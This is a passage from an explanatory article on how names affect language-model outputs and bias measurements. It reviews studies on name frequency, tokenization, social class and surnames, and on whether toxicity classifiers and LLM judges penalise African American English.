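points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A model that knows the formula has no use for the name.

Anyone building a product on a chatbot can apply this by looking up the guide price and putting it in the prompt. But the result doesn't show that the stereotype has gone, because the number largely determines the answer and leaves little room for the stereotype to affect it. And many people ask for advice because they don't have a number.

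Some of the prompts probably exaggerated the effect of names. The chess prompt ruled out an answer of 0.5, and the election prompts ruled out 50%. If a prompt gives only the names of two players, 0.5 is the sensible answer, and ruling it out forces the model to favour one of them. The purchase and salary prompts had no such rule, so their gaps are more convincing.

### Do newer models still do this?

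Salinas and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, PaLM-2, Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and overall these models were more biased than GPT-4. All of these models are now out of date. The newer models in the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues showed no clear gap against Black-coded names, but they gave yes-or-no answers, which Salinas and colleagues considered too coarse. That result doesn't show that the gaps in suggested prices and salaries have closed.

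In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models that run on a user's own hardware to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to pick names that were older, more popular, more White-coded and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, and the results varied a lot from sentence to sentence.

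Names still influence these models, but choosing a name to fill a blank is very different from treating someone well or badly. The models preferred names that are less male, whereas the advice in the earlier study favored men. A model could put a woman's name into most sentences and still suggest a lower salary for her.

In these experiments, a name mattered most when the request left something for the model to decide, such as a price when no estimate was given or the main character of a story. The exception is the drop in exam scores. The exam questions had right answers, but the prompt asked the model to imitate a persona's abilities. The experiments used different tasks and models, so effect sizes can't be compared directly between positions.

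| Name position | How researchers gave the identity | What changed | What stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Labels | Accuracy, mainly for disability and religion in GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5's overall accuracy as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person |
| User | Names | Friendliness, simplicity of language and the main characters of stories; harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases | Response quality |
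| Person discussed | Names | Suggested prices and salaries, and predicted chances of success | Most of these numbers, once the prompt supplied a relevant figure |

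## What else does a name carry besides race and gender?

Names like Emily and Lakisha can also differ in rarity, in the age and income associated with them, in how the model's software splits them up, and in whether they bring a celebrity to mind. Any of these differences could confound a comparison. Researchers have mostly studied them by looking inside models or asking people how they read names, rather than by scoring the toxicity of a chatbot speaking under each name. Experimenters can therefore use the findings to decide what to rule out, but not to estimate how large an error each property would cause.

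### Rare and common names

A language model learns about a name from the sentences that contain it, so it has fewer examples to learn from when a name is rare. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often each of 3,757 American first names appeared in the training text of four early models, or in close copies of that text. They grouped the names by the race and gender of most people who have them. The table shows how often the median name in each group appeared in two of these text collections.

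| Names | Web pages like those used for GPT-2 | Web pages used for T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women's | 1,034 | 16,843 |
| White women's | 2,142 | 41,710 |
| Black men's | 12,138 | 125,743 |
| White men's | 13,593 | 163,014 |

The typical Black woman's name was less than half as common as the typical White woman's. The gap between Black and White men's names was much smaller, and gender made more difference than race. Rarity is therefore a bigger worry in comparisons of women's names than of men's.

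To test the effect of a name's rarity, Wolfe and Caliskan replaced "Taylor" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with each of the other names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". A language model represents each word as a set of numbers, which it adjusts to fit the sentence. In all four models, the numbers for rarer names changed less from one sentence to the next (correlations between −0.52 and −0.76), so the representation of a rare name like Latisha depended less on what the sentence said about her.

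Wolfe and Caliskan called this overfitting, meaning that the models had fit too closely to the few contexts in which each rare name appeared. That explanation relied on a second measurement, but *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a bug in the code behind it. With the bug fixed, the second measurement had no statistically significant relationship with frequency. This removes the evidence for overfitting but doesn't affect the correlations from the Taylor sentences.

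Another of their results is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In BERT, an early Google model, rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words, but only with one of two word lists. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with that list and −0.02 with the other. In the other three models, no correlation exceeded 0.23 with either list. Rarity also doesn't simply make a name more stereotyped, since in BERT the more common women's names had the stronger association with family over careers.

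*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) measured how much a name's frequency and gender affect a model's predictions through the pronouns that go with the name. In BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, this effect shrank after further training on a specific task.

### Names with famous owners

A common name can also cause trouble if one person dominates the text it appears in. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave early language models a first name and looked at which word they predicted next. After "Donald" alone, the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71%. When the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend, the probability was still 34%.

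The size of the effect depended on the training text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, including news, and often completed the names of people in the news. Its predecessor, GPT, was trained on fiction and rarely did so.

Shwartz and colleagues also had the models continue sentences such as "Donald is a", 50 times for each name, and scored the results for negative sentiment. In the largest GPT-2, Donald averaged 0.55 and Barack 0.51, compared with 0.33 across all the names. A list of Black men's names that included Barack would have looked more negative partly because of how people write about one president. The most negative name was Alice, at 0.62, so a name can be an outlier without an obvious link to a politician.

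In another test, the models answered questions about short passages involving two people. Swapping the two names changed the answer between 0.2% and 15.7% of the time, depending on the model and its training. Hillary and Meghan were among the names that caused the most changes.

Searching for full names would have caught Lamar Alexander, but it wouldn't catch a first name like Denzel, which may bring the actor to mind whatever the surname.

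### Names in pieces

Frequency also affects the form in which a name reaches the model. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model reads. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer words are split into several. Wolfe and Caliskan found that BERT had a single token for 62% of White men's names, 56% of Black men's, 31% of White women's and 8% of Black women's.

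If a model treats Nichelle worse than Nancy, the cause could therefore be race or the number of tokens in the name. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the two. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, in which the person's name shouldn't affect the answer. They generated wrong answers containing particular words and counted how often BERT chose them. When the question was about Nichelle, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or 3.4%. They repeated this for 736 words to build a profile for each name, showing how often BERT chose wrong answers containing each word.

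An and Rudinger compared the profiles of 686 names, which they had sorted by race, gender and number of tokens. If a model treats two groups alike, a program that guesses a name's group from its profile should be right about half the time. For BERT, the program separated Black women's names from White women's perfectly, even when every name was a single token, so tokenization can't explain all of the racial difference. It could also usually separate single-token names from names of the same race and gender that were split into several tokens. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed similar but weaker patterns.

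The evidence that tokenization has an independent effect is weaker. An and Rudinger didn't hold name frequency constant, and names that split into more tokens tend to be rarer, so rarity may explain some of the apparent effect of splitting. Their method also detects any difference between two groups, including differences that harm neither.

Retraining BERT on questions in which names from every group appeared equally often barely reduced the differences, which suggests that most of the bias came from the original training text.

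### Nearly half a million names

Those models are long out of date, but modern tokenizers still split some groups' names more than others. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names, most of them from Florida's voter register, through 12 tokenizers, including those for GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the tokenizers treat names identically, so only eight are effectively different. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were single tokens in all 12. Even similar names can be treated differently. For example, a tokenizer can keep Emily whole but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee".

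To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei narrowed the list to 7,469 fairly common names, each with a clear association with one race and gender.

| Names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women's | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic women's | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black men's | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| White women's | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander women's | 35.6% | 6.9% |
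| Hispanic men's | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men's | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| White men's | 64.8% | 14.9% |

These percentages are generous because they include any name that was a single token in at least one of eight forms, which differed in capitalization and spacing. With GPT-5's tokenizer, 13,575 names in the full list met that standard, but only 6,769 were single tokens in their ordinary form, capitalized and preceded by a space. An experimenter needs to check the exact form used in the prompt.

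Some of the gap between groups arises because their names differ in frequency and length. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both and still found that Black-coded names had 0.42 times the odds of White-coded names of being a single token somewhere. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a White-coded name had a 50% chance, its odds would be 1, and a comparable Black-coded name would have a chance of

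0.42 / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 30%.

After the same adjustment, men's names had 3.36 times the odds of women's.

But "frequency" here is the number of people with a name in public records, and developers build tokenizers from text. If writers mention men more often than women, a man's name will get its own token sooner than a woman's name that just as many people have. The same could be true if they mention White people more often than Black people. The gap that remains after the adjustment may therefore come from how often the names appear in the training text.

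### What splitting a name changes inside a model

Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether the number of tokens in a name has consequences. They made 200 pairs of names, 25 for each of the eight groups in the table. Both names in a pair had the same race and gender associations and similar frequency and length, but one was a single token in three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B) and the other was two or three tokens in all of them. They used half of the pairs to set up their measurement and the other half to carry it out.

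Each model read a description of an applicant or patient, identical except for the name, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei didn't wait for the model to finish. They took its probabilities for the next word from a layer partway through its calculations, multiplied each adjective's probability by a weight, and added up the results. For a fellowship applicant, "excellent" had a weight of 5 and "lacking" a weight of −3.13. A model that gave "excellent" a probability of 10% and "lacking" 2% would score

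0.10 × 5 − 0.02 × 3.13 ≈ 0.44.

The table shows the single-token names' average score minus the split names'. For patients, a higher score means more concern about their health.

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average | Average at the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Patient assessment | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
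| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

On average, single-token names scored higher on all four tasks, but nearly all of this difference came from Qwen. Llama's gaps were less than a tenth as large, and Ministral's were close to zero.

The last column matters most to a chatbot's users, because a model chooses its next word from the final output. Its scores are on a different scale, so only their signs can be compared with the other columns. The gaps for hiring and patient assessment had reversed sign by the final output, and the fellowship gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment gives good evidence that Qwen processes split names differently, but it doesn't show that people with those names get worse answers.

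The researchers also shifted the models' internal representations of two names in opposite directions, for example one towards greater competence and the other towards lesser competence. This changed the models' later choices between the two people. Such shifts can therefore affect a decision, but the test doesn't show that tokenization alone shifts a name far enough to do so.

Nayeem and Rafiei present tokenization as a predictor of the differences they measured, without claiming that it caused them. They couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, and that frequency could have determined both whether a name got its own token and what the model learned about it. They advise experimenters to balance tokenization between groups or report results for single-token and split names separately.

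Bhetwal and colleagues had small models choose which of two names fitted a sentence, and found no visible effect of the number of tokens in a name. Popularity had a more consistent effect than race. All five models in their main statistical analysis leaned towards the more popular name, but only three towards the more White-coded one. Researchers who compare popular White names with rare Black ones could easily read a preference for popular names as a preference for White ones.

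### Social class

People also read social class into names, and the usual way of choosing names can make this problem worse. For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) took names from New York birth records, which include the mother's race and education. He asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race they associated with each name. The table shows how often their answers matched the race of most mothers who chose the name.

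| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The figures for White names are lower partly because Gaddis paired some of them with Black or Hispanic surnames. Still, people recognised Black names best when less educated mothers had chosen them, as with DaShawn and Tanisha, but recognised White names better when the mothers had more education, as with Claire and Jake. A researcher who picks the most recognisable names for each race will therefore tend to compare working-class Black names with middle-class White ones.

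*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models make decisions about people, had ten volunteers rate 30 names, including Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They placed Black-coded names in a lower social class in 56% of ratings, but never did so for White-coded names. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so 56% is a rough figure, but the choice of volunteers is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

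When Morla and colleagues put the same questions to four language models, one gave Black-coded names a lower social class in 93% of ratings and another, Qwen, never did. A list of names that mixes up race and class for one model may therefore not do so for another. It is useful to check by asking the model being tested, although its answer about a name on its own may not match how it uses the name in a conversation.

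The résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that a class signal doesn't always affect behaviour. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017) reanalysed an experiment in which legislators received messages under different names, and found no evidence that what the names signalled about status or political resources affected who got a reply. In Morla and colleagues' hiring test, the few reliable differences all put White men's names lowest, by a small margin. If models had penalised names for suggesting a lower class, Black-coded names should have come out lowest.

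None of this settles the matter for personas, because a chatbot told to speak as Tanisha has to invent a way of talking, possibly including a dialect, while a legislator deciding whether to answer a letter doesn't have to imitate its author. Earlier experiments found that stating a low income made personas more aggressive in three recent models. Class is probably the confound most likely to affect toxicity, though nobody seems to have tested it with names.

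Whether researchers should remove the class signal depends on their question. A company that wants to know how its chatbot portrays people called Lakisha should leave it in, because people with that name can't separate it from its associations. A researcher who wants to attribute the result to race has to separate the effect of race from that of class.

### Age and familiarity

Names go in and out of fashion, so they also suggest when someone was born. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the names of babies born in the 1970s, who are about 47 to 52 at the end of 2026. Researchers who reuse those names for one racial group and choose newer names for the other would be comparing generations as well as races. Even two names from the same years can come to suggest different ages if only one of them stays in fashion.

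Bhetwal and colleagues found that models preferred older names, but some of the test sentences were about a 45th birthday or a 20-year high-school reunion, where the older name is the sensible choice. The result shows that models associate names with ages, which is enough to make age a confound, but it is weak evidence of prejudice against younger people.

A name's familiarity is separate from how easy it is to pronounce. Morla and colleagues' volunteers rated Black-coded names as less familiar than White-coded ones, at an average of 3.01 out of 5 compared with 3.95. But they rated the Black-coded names as slightly easier to pronounce, at 4.89 compared with 4.60, partly because the White list included Geoffrey Schroeder. A researcher who used familiarity to control for ease of reading would therefore have adjusted in the wrong direction.

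The volunteers also read Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born in 95% of ratings. A difference between the results for Maria Rodriguez and Emily Walsh could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration instead of ethnicity.

### What a surname adds

A surname can strengthen or weaken the racial signal of a first name. In Gaddis's survey, people read Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time when the names appeared alone, 82.5% with a surname common among Black Americans, and 66.5% with a White surname. Hispanic surnames largely overrode White first names, which people read as White 87.3% of the time alone but 17.8% with a Hispanic surname.

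Few surnames signal that someone is Black. Of the 1,000 most common in the United States, only nine belong mostly to Black people. About 90% of people named Washington are Black, compared with 66% of those named Booker and 53% of those named Jackson. Gaddis describes a hiring experiment that paired generic or White first names with Black surnames and found no discrimination, possibly because employers didn't recognise the applicants as Black.

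*Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to a particular race also depends on who lives nearby. An employer in Boston can use local knowledge to interpret a name, but a model whose system prompt contains only "Lakisha Jackson" has to rely on what its training text associates with the name.

Suitable surnames are scarce, so researchers may be tempted to give a whole group the same one, as Salinas and colleagues did with Washington, which is also the name of a president and a capital city. Using several surnames for each group, with the same set for its men and women, would be safer.

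### The limits of sorting people by name

All of these experiments use names to stand for groups, but the names often match the groups poorly. Researchers have used both Latoya and Keisha to signal a Black applicant. In the New York records, 84% of children named Latoya had Black mothers, but only 56% of those named Keisha did. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. An experiment with distinctive names therefore provides little evidence about how a chatbot would portray the other four fifths.

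The categories also leave people out. An and Rudinger sorted names by sex at birth, so they couldn't study nonbinary people or the names that transgender people choose. They included a name only if more than half of its bearers belonged to one group. A stricter cutoff makes the signal clearer but excludes more people, and no American Indian or Alaska Native name met this one.

These objections are most serious when someone uses a name to guess an individual's race or gender, as a company might when checking how its chatbot treats real users. Any such check will misclassify many people, for example by counting a Black user named Emily as White. An experiment with invented people avoids that mistake. Researchers only need to establish what readers or models associate with the name, though birth records alone aren't enough for that.

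### Choosing comparable names

A researcher who wants to compare a Black-coded man's name with a White-coded one could choose DaQuan or Jabari from Gaddis's data. About 92% of the children with each name have Black mothers, so the two names seem to signal race equally well. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

Nayeem and Rafiei's matching formula shows how easily a careful procedure can miss this. It adds up the following penalties, so a lower total means a closer match:

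- the difference in the logarithms of how many people have each name
- 0.25 for each letter of difference in length
- 1.5 times the difference in the share of bearers who belong to the chosen race
- 1.5 times the difference in the share who belong to the chosen gender
- 0.25 if the first letters differ

Assume that DaQuan and Jabari are equally common and belong only to men. Both have six letters, so the total is

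1.5 × (0.921 − 0.918) + 0.25 ≈ 0.25.

That is a close match, given that a name twice as common as its partner would add 0.69 for frequency alone. The formula has no penalty for class. A class penalty with the same weight of 1.5 would add 1.5 × (0.568 − 0.128) = 0.66 and raise the total to 0.91.

In this invented example, the researcher chooses Jabari, a name shared by 1,000 people, and looks for a White-coded partner. The race penalty no longer applies, because the two names are now supposed to differ in race. Both candidates for the partner are six-letter men's names beginning with J.

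| Candidate | People with the name | Mothers with some college | Frequency penalty | Class penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| B | 3,000 | 55% | 1.10 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

Candidate A ranks first under the formula. It is about as common as Jabari but suggests a much less educated family. Candidate B matches Jabari on class but is three times as common. The ranking depends on the formula's weights, which are a matter of judgement. For a test of toxicity, B may be the better choice, because class could plausibly affect how rude a character is. Testing both names would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

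The researcher still has to run both full names through the tokenizer of the model under test, look for famous people with either name, and check that the names suggest similar ages. The researcher also has to test whether Jabari is recognised as a Black name. People recognise Black names as Black less often when educated mothers favour them, so a name that matches better on class may signal race more weakly. If the chatbot speaks the same way under both names, it may be treating the two races alike, or it may not have associated Jabari with Black men.

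## Does the toxicity score measure hostility or dialect?

Matching two names carefully doesn't help if the classifier that scores the replies mistakes dialect for hostility. Dialect can raise Jabari's toxicity score only if the name leads the chatbot to write in African American English (AAE) and the classifier scores AAE as toxic.

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar. In "he be walking to school", "be" means he does so regularly. Speakers can leave out "is", as in "she fun", and can use several negatives to express a single negation, as in "I ain't doing nothing wrong". A sentence can have any of these features without being hostile.

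### Do models write in AAE under a Black-coded name?

Nobody seems to have published a count of AAE features in replies written under names like Lakisha Booker. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) came closest, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak exactly like people with names such as Ebony Washington and Connor Miller, and also tried labels such as "a Black woman". They then checked whether the replies were closer to what members of a group had written as themselves or to what other people had written about or in imitation of that group.

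For Black personas, names usually brought the replies closer to Black participants' own answers than labels did. Dialect could be part of the reason, but the researchers measured only how similar the answers were overall and didn't count AAE features or score the replies for toxicity. Labels did affect GPT-4's style. It used greetings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man, though none of these involves AAE grammar.

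*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) provides more direct evidence on what models do when the prompt states a race. Dunlap and McCoy had three small models play an African American man or woman telling their life story to an interviewer. In the prompt, they asked for natural, conversational speech but didn't mention AAE. They then compared 1,000 stories from each model with 272 real interviews with AAE speakers. The table shows how often three features appeared per 10,000 sentences.

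| Feature | Real speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Several negatives for one | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Be" for regular actions | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never wrote "ain't", the dialect's best-known marker, while Gemma used it three times as often as real speakers. Gemma and Llama both seem to have exaggerated this marker, but they used the other two features much less than real speakers did.

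The counts for dropping "is" or "are" are harder to trust. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini did this almost twice as often as real speakers, which would be strange for a model that hardly ever wrote "ain't". The program that looked for dropped verbs was 96% accurate, but it found them in fewer than 4% of real speakers' sentences, so a program that never found any would be about as accurate.

Dunlap and McCoy had no White personas for comparison, so some of the extra uses of "ain't" may come from the folksy style of a life story. The stories were also often about poverty, gangs and absent fathers, and a toxicity classifier might give higher scores to those subjects even in standard English.

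Models can write convincing AAE when asked. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral a few real examples of AAE and told them to continue a text in it. They then had 228 Black Americans judge the results alongside real speech and writing, without saying which was which. The judges found the models' AAE as authentic as the human texts, and neither mocking nor offensive. GPT-4o-mini was also the model that almost never used "ain't" in the interviews, so its standard English there wasn't due to inability.

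In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, Sandoval and colleagues found that most wanted either standard English or the option to switch, especially in formal settings. If a chatbot started writing in AAE because of a name, its users would not get to make that choice.

Models use little African American English (AAE) even when continuing a conversation in it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 excerpts from real interviews with AAE speakers and asked GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to write what one of the speakers would say next. The prompts didn't mention dialect. At least one of five AAE features appeared in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the real ones. The human figure is rough because it comes from only 100 turns.

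The models also used AAE very unevenly. Each model wrote 50 continuations of every excerpt. For about half the excerpts or more, depending on the model, none of the 50 contained any of the features, but for a handful of excerpts nearly all did. A name experiment with only a few requests could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a persona uses the dialect.

Training probably explains some of this reluctance. Developers have used Perspective API to remove toxic text from training data, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that this removes a disproportionate amount of AAE because the tool flags it too often. That may have made chatbots less likely to write the dialect. Later in training, reward models score a chatbot's replies, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which these models often gave higher scores to standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African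 American English* (2026), six open models favored standard English continuations even when the text had begun in AAE.

A Black-coded name alone therefore probably produces little AAE in most of these models. The instruction to "speak exactly like" someone could produce more, since it tells the model to imitate a voice, and Gemma's results show that some models overdo the dialect. Researchers can check this by running a carefully chosen dialect detector on the replies. In De Timmerman and colleagues' tests, the version of Gemini that reasons before it answers found nearly all the AAE features, and about 85% of its detections were correct. Without reasoning, more than 40% of Gemini's detections were wrong.

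### How classifiers learned to score AAE as toxic

There is much better evidence for the second step. Classifiers learn from texts that people have rated, and in 2019 Sap and colleagues found that raters in widely used collections of tweets were more likely to label tweets toxic if they contained markers of AAE. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which summarises their results, classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was in how people read the tweets.

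Hiring different raters may not be enough to solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to see posts in African American English (AAE) as racist, but that raters' race made no difference to how they rated AAE. Changing the classifier has had limited success. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a finding that classifiers could wrongly flag as much as 46% of harmless AAE text. Its method trained a classifier to ignore signs of the dialect, which reduced such errors by only 2.2% to 3.2%.

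Perspective API's scores also rise with AAE. In RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings that Deshpande and colleagues used, the toxicity score had a correlation of 0.16 with the likelihood that an opening was in AAE, and 0.21 for the second halves of the same sentences. Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 3% and 4% of the variation in scores.

They also don't prove that the tool was wrong. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains that researchers usually estimate the likelihood of AAE with a program trained on 60 million tweets and their locations. Texts that this program identifies as AAE could also contain more swearing or more arguments. To separate dialect from content, researchers need pairs of texts that mean the same thing in different dialects.

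Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) print a few such pairs in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. Perspective API gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. Detoxify, an open classifier, gave them 0.03 and 0.76, and a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased gave them 0.02 and 0.53. The second sentence is as affectionate as the first and has unusual spelling but no AAE grammar, so unfamiliar words may have raised its scores.

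In the main part of the study, Resende and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, YouTube reviews and two sets of spoken interviews. Using more of these expressions tended to raise toxicity scores, even after the researchers adjusted for grammar and other features of the language. The effect was stronger online than in the interviews. Because they measured vocabulary, the results are most relevant to chatbots that imitate slang. A persona that only occasionally drops "is" might be affected less.

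### Are LLM judges better?

An LLM judge has read far more AAE than an older classifier, so it might understand the dialect better. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested this with 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. One experiment changed the dialect of a text and the other the name in it. They produced more than four million judgments, but only 144,402 were about dialect.

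For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages that expressed frustration or confronted someone. Each text had a standard English version and an AAE version with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message was toxic.

Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the AAE messages toxic more often. The average gap was 0.091, or about nine more "toxic" labels per 100 messages. All 19 models also rated the AAE messages angrier, by an average of 0.153. LLM judges are therefore biased in the same direction as the older classifiers. The sizes of the two biases can't be compared, because one is a share of yes-or-no answers and the other is an average score between 0 and 1.

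The agreement between models is impressive, but the toxicity result comes from only 20 pairs of messages, however many times the models judged them. The messages were also confrontational, and the gap could be smaller for ordinary replies. A model that scores an angry message differently depending on dialect may still rate a recipe as harmless in either one.

Törnberg created the AAE by adding features from a fixed list wherever the grammar allowed, including spellings such as "gon'" and word endings such as "-in'", rather than by sampling real speech. Dialect features were therefore probably more frequent than in most conversations. The models also received texts in batches of ten that usually mixed the two dialects, which might have made the contrast more noticeable. The study had no casual standard English version, with words like "gonna", so we can't tell how much of the gap came from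 informality.

Models that judge tone have a related problem. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six open models labelled AAE tweets and their standard English translations as positive, negative or neutral. The two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of those differences came from imperfect translation, and the figures don't show which version got the more negative label. Still, a study that compares the warmth of two personas would have trouble relying on a judge whose labels differ this often between versions of the same tweet.

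In a 2019 study, telling human raters about the dialect made them fairer. The same might work for an LLM judge, but Törnberg's prompts didn't mention dialect, so the experiment doesn't test this.

### Should the judge see the name?

For the names experiment, Törnberg put 200 first names into short, bland introductions, such as one in which the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. None was about toxicity, and the closest was whether the person was aggressive. Eighteen of the 19 models answered yes to that question more often for Black-coded names than for White-coded ones, but the average gap was only 0.012. The gap was statistically significant in just one model, where it was 0.057.

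Some questions appeared in both experiments, which allows a fairer comparison of names with dialect. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers.

| Is the speaker or text... | Black-coded name instead of a White-coded one | AAE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| professional in tone? | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| educated? | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| hireable? | +0.031 | −0.305 |
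| self-disciplined? | −0.060 | −0.148 |

Dialect had a much larger effect than names on every question, and for hireability the two effects went in opposite directions. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models specifically not to penalise Black-coded names in hiring, because that kind of bias is easy to test for. If so, a judge that passes a test with names could still be biased against AAE.

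The effect of names on aggression may be larger than 0.012 in other circumstances. Hardly anyone would call a person who enjoys quiet moments at home aggressive, so the models had little room to show a difference. The Black-coded names also include Chadwick, Harriet and Derrick, which many readers wouldn't recognise as Black, and Bessie and Mable, which suggest an elderly woman. Törnberg chose the names partly by how closely a language model associated them with each group.

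A judge that sees the persona's name could therefore add a small bias. If it rated 5% of replies as aggressive under one set of names and 6% under another, that wouldn't show that the chatbot had behaved differently, because the gap was about as large in Törnberg's experiment, where the texts were identical.

The researcher can easily avoid this problem by leaving the system prompt out of what the judge reads and replacing the name with a neutral placeholder wherever it appears in the reply. The dialect remains, though, and it is a stronger cue than the name.

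### How large could the false difference be?

The false difference depends on both steps. If the judge's penalty for AAE is the same in every reply, then

false difference = (extra share of replies in AAE) × (penalty for AAE).

In an invented example, a chatbot writes 14% of its replies as Lakisha in AAE and none of its replies as Emily. With Törnberg's average penalty for toxicity, the judge would wrongly add

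0.14 × 0.091 ≈ 0.013

to the share of Lakisha's replies that it calls toxic, or little more than one reply in 100. Dialect could then explain a very small gap between the names but not a large one.

In the 2023 test that used race labels, ChatGPT failed a check for offensiveness 9.3 percentage points more often as a Black person than as a White one. At Törnberg's penalty, dialect could explain that whole gap only if nearly every reply in the Black persona was in AAE. But a classifier that wrongly flagged 46% of AAE replies and no standard English ones would produce the same gap if only a fifth of those replies were in AAE. Without knowing the classifier's error rate and how often the persona used AAE, we can't tell whether hostility or dialect explains the gap.

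Keeping the highest of several scores, as Deshpande and colleagues did, makes dialect matter more. If each reply has an independent 14% chance of being in AAE, the chance that at least one of five will be is

1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%.

One misread reply is enough to raise the highest score, even if the other four are in standard English.

### Repeating old results without Perspective API

Comparing toxicity scores from different years was already risky before Google decided to close Perspective API. Its developers retrained the model from time to time, but they did not number the versions and did not always tell users about the changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service to rescore the same RealToxicityPrompts texts more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts that counted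 as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%.

The changes also affected comparisons between models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same replies from 37 models in HELM, a public ranking, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. In another case, the toxicity reported for a method of making models safer fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. The researchers found no announcement that explained the difference.

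If a researcher scored all the replies within a few days, changes to the classifier probably didn't distort the comparison between Lakisha and Emily, because both sets went through the same version. But if Lakisha's score is better in 2026 than in 2023, some of the apparent improvement could come from changes to the classifier.

Updates may also have changed the penalty for AAE. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw never documented who had rated the training texts. Without that record, outside researchers could measure the bias against the dialect but not trace it to the raters, their instructions or the texts.

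Hartmann and colleagues also mention that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, around 80 or 90 words. This limit wasn't in its published documentation. A long chatbot reply that began politely and ended with an insult could have received a low score.

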